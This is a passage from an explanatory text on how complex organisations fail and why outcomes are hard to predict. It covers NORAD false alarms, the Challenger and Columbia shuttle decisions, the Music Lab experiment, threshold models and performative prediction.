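Rochlin and colleagues also followed one carrier whose preparation the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher. This supports the claim about training, but the evidence comes from one ship and rests on the observers' impressions. The way the group chose its cases is a larger weakness. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that studying only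 organisations with good records cannot show that their practices caused those records, because organisations with bad records might train just as hard.

The third feature contradicts Perrow's argument that no organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. The officers on duty on 3 June 1980 managed to combine the two for the most important decision. SAC's controller followed a standing rule and had the engines started, while people at several posts compared what they saw and judged the warning false. They managed less well with the Pacific aircraft, which took off because procedure required it, even though officers had already judged the warning false.

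A sailor on a carrier also has an easier decision than SAC's controller had. Leveson and colleagues noted that junior sailors may only abort a landing, which is nearly always the safe choice when there is little other traffic. The controller had no choice that was always safe. He might lose the bombers to a real attack if he kept the crews in their barracks, but if he started the engines, Soviet officers might notice and raise their own alert. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

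### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had been no accidental nuclear war and the armed forces had the money, discipline and training that the Berkeley group considered important. The theories predict different evidence in the archives, and the early-warning incidents bear on several of those predictions.

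| | High-reliability theory expects | Normal accident theory expects | Evidence from early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other aims | Superiors refused to fund a test computer |
| Backup | It makes the system safer | It adds complexity and new hazards | A backup bomber crashed near the radar it was watching |
| Authority | Trained people act well on the spot | Local judgement and central rules collide | Officers spotted the false data, but an aircraft still took off |
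| Learning | Near misses lead to corrections | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons | Test data caused false alarms in 1962 and again in 1979 |

One of Sagan's best examples involves the armed B-52 that Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept flying near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s. If SAC lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, SAC would have lost the radar and its backup at once, as it would expect to in a Soviet attack.

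In 1979 NORAD was still mixing tests with live warnings, as it had in a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for a real attack and reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida.

Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow's theory much more strongly than its rival. He also thought that officials learned badly from the false alarms, because they blamed a chip or a tape and avoided examining how they had designed the system. That seems a little too harsh. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and both the test centre and the new message format were changes to the design. The organisation learned, though only after false alarms had reached bomber crews or put planes in the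 air.

### Why backup can disappoint

Suppose two warning channels each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, they fail together one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose 5% of failures come from a cause the channels share, such as a common power supply.

- Both fail from the shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
- Both fail from separate causes with probability 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009.
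- The total is about 0.00059, or one time in 1,700.

The pair then fails about six times as often as in the simple calculation. Adding a third channel helps very little. If all three were fully independent, they would fail together one time in a million, but if the same shared cause disables all three, they do so about one time in 2,000. It would be better to spend the money on finding the shared cause.

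Such common-cause failures happen in well-run industries. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a three-engine airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight from Miami in the 1980s. The engines were separate machines, but the same mechanics had serviced all three and had fitted each one with new oil plugs that lacked sealing rings.

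Backups also make a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, engineers had added a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

People also change their behaviour. In a later article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan described how guards or inspectors may take less care when they know someone else is also checking, and how managers who feel protected may run the system harder. In his reports to Carter, Brown put a lot of weight on "human safeguards" against false data. But Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

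Backup has another drawback in a warning system. If officers act only when both channels report an attack, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. If each channel misses one attack in 100, officers following that rule will miss about two in 100. SAC dealt with this by starting engines on a single report and requiring much more evidence before doing anything irreversible. That compromise is sensible as long as starting the engines is harmless.

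The direct line from the sensors was the best backup in June 1980 because it bypassed the faulty equipment at NORAD. The other two clues depended on the fault being erratic. If the chip had sent every post the same data showing a plausible, steadily growing attack, the officers would have had only the sensors to check the warning against.

### The criticism of both schools

The safety engineers Dulac and colleagues thought the two schools were talking about different kinds of system. In their view, aircraft carriers and air traffic control do not refute Perrow because neither is tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep planes far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Designers and managers build in this slack deliberately, and the good safety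 record is what Perrow's theory would predict.

They also questioned whether the Berkeley group's lessons would apply to other organisations. A peacetime aircraft carrier has little reason to take risks, whereas most organisations exist to make or do something, and safety gets in the way of that. The Berkeley researchers had themselves written that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which few people who run new technology could claim.

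This is persuasive for air traffic control but less so for carriers. Rochlin and colleagues reported that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, which sounds a lot like interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues argued that combat would reveal the carriers' limits, but they found no accident statistics for comparing peacetime with wartime. One of their two examples, the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, was a cruiser, not a carrier.

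They objected that Perrow considered no remedy except redundancy. They agreed that extra safety devices add complexity, but argued that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Engineers can do this without listing every possible accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. The objection somewhat overstates Perrow's position, since he had noticed that some reactors had more slack than others, but it is still a good reply to his claim that such systems are beyond repair.

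After the false alarms, NORAD moved its tests to another building because testing and live warning should never have shared a computer. It also took the missile counts out of the line test, so a wrong digit there could no longer look like an attack. Both changes removed a dangerous interaction without adding another layer of checking. Neither changed the flight time of a missile, which is the main reason the system is tightly coupled. Only changes to the weapons, or to the plans for using them quickly, could give people more time.

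### Luck or good defences

Hart and Goldwater found the June incidents reassuring because the electronics had produced false data but people had recognised it, and so "the total system worked properly". GAO wrote that the same incidents had "nearly caused an international crisis". Leveson and colleagues remarked that one could read Sagan's whole collection of near misses as a story of either luck or robust defences.

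Sagan argued that luck mattered because officers could have been much readier to believe the alarms if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day instead of eleven weeks later, the officers could not have said that the sensors showed nothing.

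If a false alarm and an alarming launch each last half an hour, and there is one such launch every eighteen months, a given false alarm would overlap with a launch by chance about once in 13,000 times. But this calculation assumes that the two events are independent, as did the calculation for two perfect backup channels. In a crisis they would have a shared cause, because both sides would probably be moving and exercising their forces, and officers would already half expect an attack.

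The near misses are good evidence about the early checks, which officers used many times a month, but provide very little evidence about the last ones. If each threat assessment conference had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly leading to a missile attack conference, the chance of getting through four without a mistake would still be about 66% (0.9⁴). The clean record up to June 1980 is therefore compatible with a quite unreliable final check.

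## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

By January 1986 NASA, the US space agency, also had a record of safe flights to reason from, having launched the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew. On 28 January the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the 25th flight, and all seven people aboard died. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued that it was too cold to launch. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later based her theory of the "normalisation of deviance" on this case. In her theory, people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it.

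### The joints and their seals

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle for its first two minutes. Morton Thiokol made them in Utah in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site in Florida. This left each booster with three "field joints", where the rim of one steel case slotted into the next and two rubber O-rings around the booster closed the gap. A layer of putty was supposed to keep burning gas off the rings. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup.

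According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol had calculated that pressure would tighten the booster joint, but a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened the gap in the joint by up to 0.052 inch. The rings had to spring outward to keep the gap sealed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a new design, and in 1979 one of their memos called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered much, and the design stayed the same.

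By December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. Headquarters then waived the rule that such parts must have a backup. Many managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Cold made both O-rings slower to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A real joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Both rings were made of the same rubber and were equally cold, so low temperature could make both the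 seal and its backup fail.

### How burned rings became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Each time it did, NASA and Thiokol found a reason to keep flying.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inch off a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Burned primary rings in two joints | Calculated that burning could not exceed 0.090 inch, and showed that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed |
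| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Judged it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; the secondary had lost 0.032 inch | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 safety margin was only about 5%, though a later test showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inch missing. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that he should have doubted the analysis for the field joints too if it had failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the damaged primary ring had probably never been able to seal, that a low-pressure leak test could miss such a fault, and that the field joints already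 underwent a stronger test.

The leak test was causing damage. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they held. Putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them at ignition. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers on both sides knew about this effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the primary ring was sound.

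By the summer of 1985, some of Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the damage. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to his vice president in July that the same failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, NASA headquarters received a full briefing on the damage, which recommended faster work on a remedy but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In October, Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal task force with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

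In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing this one. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had wanted to close an unsolved problem, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

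### The teleconference

On 27 January forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F for the launch planned for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from their testimony.

Thiokol recommended against launching until the O-rings reached 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. Boisjoly said that sealing a gap with cold rubber was like using a brick instead of a sponge. He had inspected the rings from that flight and found the grease between them black with soot. The managers asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse.

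Mulloy thought the data did not change NASA's reasons for flying. O-rings had sealed at 30°F in a test rig, and Thiokol had fired a test motor at 40°F without damage, though workers had smoothed its putty by hand, which they could not do on a real booster. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and he objected to Thiokol setting one on the eve of a launch. He later conceded that he might have said such a limit would make them wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice.

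Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his vote. Around eleven o'clock Thiokol told NASA that the evidence about cold was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

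A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six field joints held the next day, so a prediction that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. Something similar happened on the morning of the launch, when Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that the flight was safe, because there was ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers did not take this as a vote against launching.

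Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director knew that Thiokol had objected, and the launch director later testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known.

The air was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the commission estimated that the joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). Both O-rings failed in the lowest field joint of the right booster.

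### The flights missing from the comparison

When the participants discussed temperature, they compared the flights with damaged rings only with one another. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. Nobody included the flights that had come back with undamaged rings, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. For the field joints, the full record looked like this:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
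|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The Presidential Commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. The pattern also holds among the 15 flights that had the harsher leak test, which include all four cold ones, so the test alone is unlikely to explain it. In that group, gas damaged the field joints on all four cold flights but on only two of the 11 warm ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 90 times.

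In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used the earlier flights to estimate how the chance of ring damage changed with temperature, and then how likely that damage was to lead to disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% figure is less certain because it assumes that the trend continued down to 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The statisticians also had the advantage of knowing which variable to examine.

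Even so, nobody on the call would knowingly have taken a 13% risk. At those odds, *Challenger* would probably have come back, and managers could then have cited a safe flight at 31°F as evidence that the cold did not matter. At a 2% risk per flight, NASA would still have had a 50% chance of losing a shuttle within about 35 flights, so waiting for a warm day would have saved this crew but left later ones with a dangerous joint.

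NASA had the records for this kind of calculation but little interest in doing it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Did the managers break the rules?

Vaughan studied the archives for *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, she concluded that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives that they understood to be at risk. People had conformed to their organisation's norms, which had shifted with each flight that came back safely. She had started out believing the official report, which she told Columbia Magazine seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

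Vaughan added two mechanisms to the normalisation of deviance. The first was a "culture of production", in which engineers and managers took tight budgets and schedules for granted, so flying with known flaws seemed like ordinary work. The second was "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour kept people from seeing the whole problem, even when nobody was hiding anything. In February 1985, for instance, a Marshall review received an 18-page analysis which noted that cold made leaks more likely, but headquarters got a one-page version that did not mention temperature.

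The opposing view is that managers received a clear warning and rejected it. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls the assumption behind such explanations the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh costs and benefits and knowingly choose to do wrong.

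Several facts support Vaughan's account. NASA held all the required reviews, and Mulloy had the authority to waive his own launch constraint. Hardy would have accepted a refusal from Thiokol. The engineers had also accepted burned O-rings for years, and Boisjoly testified that he was comfortable flying in normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued longest against the launch that night, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the problem.

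Other facts fit Vaughan's account less well. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme manager's level, and Marshall did not report this one. Earlier damage had been judged acceptable because it stayed within past experience. The engineers applied the same standard when they refused to go below 53°F, so the managers had to set it aside to launch. Vaughan answers that in NASA's culture, an engineer who could not support an argument with numbers had lost it. That explains why the managers felt justified, but they had not asked for numbers showing that 31°F was safe.

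Vaughan therefore explains the years before the launch better than she explains the last night. Over those years, competent people accepted more and more damage without anyone deciding to endanger a crew. On the last night, the engineers recognised the danger and said so, but people with power over them wanted a different answer. The schedule's influence is harder to judge. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but Boisjoly thought his managers were under great pressure to launch. Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, complained that explanations like Vaughan's substitute culture for power, and he seems to be right about the last night.

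### Two theories of slow decline

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already described such a build-up in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which he based on official inquiries. During what he called the "incubation period", which often lasts years, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then something sets off the disaster, and people revise their beliefs.

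One of his main cases was a collision at Hixon, in Staffordshire, in 1968. A train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and eleven people died. The transporter needed about a minute to get across, but the crossing gave about 24 seconds' warning. The haulage company had written to British Railways after an earlier narrow escape at a similar crossing and received a dismissive reply.

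Inspectors measured the damage to the shuttle's O-rings and filed reports on it, just as engineers had written down the danger before Three Mile Island, so "unnoticed" is too strong a word. Turner's idea of a "decoy", in which people deal with a visible, well-defined problem and overlook a worse one, fits better. At a nine o'clock meeting on the morning of the launch, NASA's senior managers discussed the ice on the pad but apparently not the effect of cold on the O-rings.

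The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, it takes more effort than people can sustain; beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, so the work tends to drift towards the third boundary. That boundary is hard to see because a system with several layers of protection usually survives when someone weakens one. Rasmussen thought making the boundary visible would be more useful than continuing to fight individual errors.

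Parts of the shuttle's history fit Rasmussen's model, in which pressure from costs and workload pushes organisations towards the boundary of safe operation. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest, and Marshall wanted to clear its list of old problems. In April 1985 the second O-ring stopped the gas, so nobody learned how close that flight had come to disaster. But a stricter safety check, not a cheaper or easier way of working, caused much of the increase in O-ring damage. The model also gives no way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary. Nearly every organisation is under these pressures, so they cannot by themselves show which one is about to have an accident.

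### Columbia, 2003

After *Challenger*, NASA added a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that limited how far the gap in the booster joint could open, and no booster joint failed in the next 110 flights. Boisjoly wanted broader changes, and wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the accident had not led to enough rethinking of risk.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. As the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members. Under the design rules, nothing was supposed to hit the orbiter during launch. But foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had good pictures, and managers had begun to regard it as a maintenance problem. Three months before *Columbia*'s launch, a large piece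 from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and NASA had kept flying.

People had worried about the heat shield for years. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a risk analyst recalls that in 1988 NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts told her they were worried about the shuttle's protective tiles. The foam broke a carbon panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile, but both protected the shuttle from the same heat.

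The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had not obtained them. Once again the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and this time they needed the pictures to do it. A computer model predicted serious damage, but analysts discounted the result because the model usually overestimated. They were also using it far outside its range, since the piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than those in its test data. The board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. In a new preface to her book, Vaughan traced the accident to a similar decision process.

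Time pressure explains less about the loss of *Columbia* than about the decision to launch *Challenger*. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to argue against the launch, whereas *Columbia* was in orbit for 16 days. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early in the flight, it might have been able to send another shuttle, *Atlantis*, to rescue the crew.

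## The Music Lab experiment, 2006

A system can be unpredictable even when nothing in it has broken. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes several groups of similar people who chose among the same songs on the same website. A song could do well in one group and poorly in another, even though the software worked as intended and nobody made a mistake.

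The researchers wanted to explain why a few songs, books and films sell far more than the rest, even though professionals keep failing to identify them in advance. Salganik and Watts (2009) note in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. A fan could reply that the book was simply what readers wanted and the publishers had missed it. Testing that explanation would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

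### Eight versions of one market

Visitors to the Music Lab website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate each from one to five stars, and download any they liked for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers.

The experiment required songs that participants did not already know. Salganik and colleagues drew bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any that toured widely or had a large following. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. The researchers also asked participants about a band that did not exist, and 15.5% claimed to have at least heard of it.

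The software assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. About 1,400 people in the "independent" group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", had about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, and nobody could see another world's counts.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with different people. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so its popularity was harder to ignore.

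### Measuring inequality and luck

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all the downloads in its group. They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world and 5% in another, the difference for that pair was 3 percentage points. They averaged these differences over all the pairs and then over all the songs.

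Two groups of 700 people will differ a little by chance even if nobody influences anyone else. The researchers therefore split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured how much the halves differed. They attributed only variation beyond that level to people seeing others' choices.

| | First experiment: random order | Second experiment: sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
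| Chance that a visitor to a world played its top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficients of the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, the songs' shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, whose Gini coefficient in the second experiment was 0.19. The shares also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. According to Salganik and Watts, unpredictability rose by about 50% from the first experiment to the second. This increase is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

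Some of the extra inequality under the second layout may have come from a song's position on the page, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, even if they don't care what others like. The first experiment avoided this problem by listing songs in random order, and the download counts still made success more unequal and less predictable.

### How far quality mattered

The researchers used the independent group's choices to measure each song's appeal when nobody could copy anyone. Appealing songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the most appealing songs varied the most between worlds, so hits were harder to predict than failures.

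Averaging over all eight worlds removed much of the effect of luck. The songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Salganik and Watts suspected that an average over thousands of worlds would depend strongly on appeal, but a record company releases a song into only one world, where luck isn't averaged out.

Making a song look popular could also make it popular. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. Most songs then moved towards their false position. The reversal did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

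Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to pick hits because what anyone can know beforehand is limited, not because they are bad judges of taste. Of the three meanings of "unpredictable", this is closest to "uncomputable". More research on the songs or the listeners could not have shown which songs the first few visitors to a world would happen to download.

The size of this effect outside the experiment is less certain. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions. But real listeners may also hear many more songs. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, success seemed more predictable than before. These participants played about seven songs each instead of three or four, which may have kept good songs from going unnoticed.

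### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out how small differences between people can lead to very different results for a crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he considers decisions with two options, such as whether to join a riot, join a strike or walk out of a dull lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Thresholds differ because people weigh the risks and benefits differently.

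Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

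Granovetter also tried a more natural distribution of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if its standard deviation (a measure of spread) is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just over. A survey of the crowd's average attitude would not detect this difference.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Then 37% of the crowds will have nobody to start a riot. Another 14% will have one person to start it and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of all crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce a large riot.

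Early choices affected later ones in the Music Lab, as in Granovetter's model, but the source of the uncertainty is different. Granovetter's crowd is predictable to anyone who knows every threshold, though in practice nobody could measure them precisely enough. His results also depend on the crowd being near a tipping point. A slight change in the standard deviation of the thresholds matters much only when it is near 12.2. When he added friendships to the crowd that had stopped at one rioter, the total rarely rose above five or ten.

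### Forecasts that change what they predict

The download counts in Music Lab described the past, but they changed what people did next. A forecast can also change what people do, as with Merton's self-defeating predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

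In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even though it affects the outcome. If outcomes have an upper and a lower limit and change smoothly with the forecast, at least one public forecast will be right. The proof can be drawn as a square, with the possible forecasts along the bottom and the outcomes they would cause up the side. A forecast is right wherever the outcome equals it, which is anywhere on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so the line must touch the diagonal somewhere. The proof does not provide a way to find that point.

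Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. They called a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model is "performatively stable" if it best fits the data that its own use produces. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would fit the data from its own use better than this one does.

Suppose a chain of shops forecasts a record's weekly sales, in thousands, and promotes the record in proportion to the forecast. Actual sales are 10 plus *e* times the forecast, where *e* is the strength of the feedback. Each week the chain uses the previous week's sales as its forecast.

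- If *e* is 0.5 and the first forecast is 10, sales are 15. The next forecast is 15, which leads to sales of 17.5, then 18.75, and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.
- If *e* is 1, sales are always 10 more than the forecast, so no forecast can be right.
- If *e* is 1.5, the figures grow from 10 to 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and they keep growing until the chain runs out of buyers. If there are only 100 (thousand) of them, a forecast of 100 will then be correct, but only because the chain's own promotion has made it so.
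- If *e* is −1.5, a high forecast puts buyers off. A forecast of 10 leads to no sales, and a forecast of 0 leads to sales of 10, so the chain goes back and forth forever. A forecast of 4 would have been right.

In the general case described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε is how far the data move when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of that error. In the record example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that *e* lies between −1 and 1.

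*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that simple retraining may never settle, or may settle far from the best result. One remedy is to change the model more slowly. If the chain with *e* = −1.5 moved its forecast only halfway towards last week's sales, the forecast would go from 10 to 5, 3.75 and about 4.06, and soon reach 4. This would not help when *e* is 1.5. Without a limit on buyers, the only correct forecast would then be −20, and every step would still move further from it.

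Perdomo (2025) goes further against Morgenstern in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many kinds of groups chosen beforehand. This holds even if people's reactions change abruptly, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range and the forecaster can choose predictions partly at random.

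The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a bar will be crowded, and people go only if the forecast is below 50%. Any fixed forecast will be badly wrong. But if the app picks 49% or 51% at random each night, the bar will be crowded on about half the nights, which matches the average forecast. It will still be crowded every night the forecast is 49%.

Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be useless for distinguishing one case from another. Suppose teachers give pupils help in exact proportion to their predicted chance of passing, and this help alone decides who passes. If the model predicts 50% for everyone, half will pass. The prediction is correct on average but does not help anyone identify which pupils will pass. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, they all pass, and if it predicts 0%, they all fail. These two predictions are equally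 accurate. A forecaster can improve accuracy by understanding people better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by changing their lives, which they call "steering", so accuracy cannot be the only aim.

Software can create this kind of feedback loop without anyone planning it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. The estimates can influence what people pay, and those sales then become data for the next estimates. Users' reactions to a chatbot can distort the figures that its maker uses to improve it, and trading algorithms can react to one another within seconds.

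### Predicting single lives

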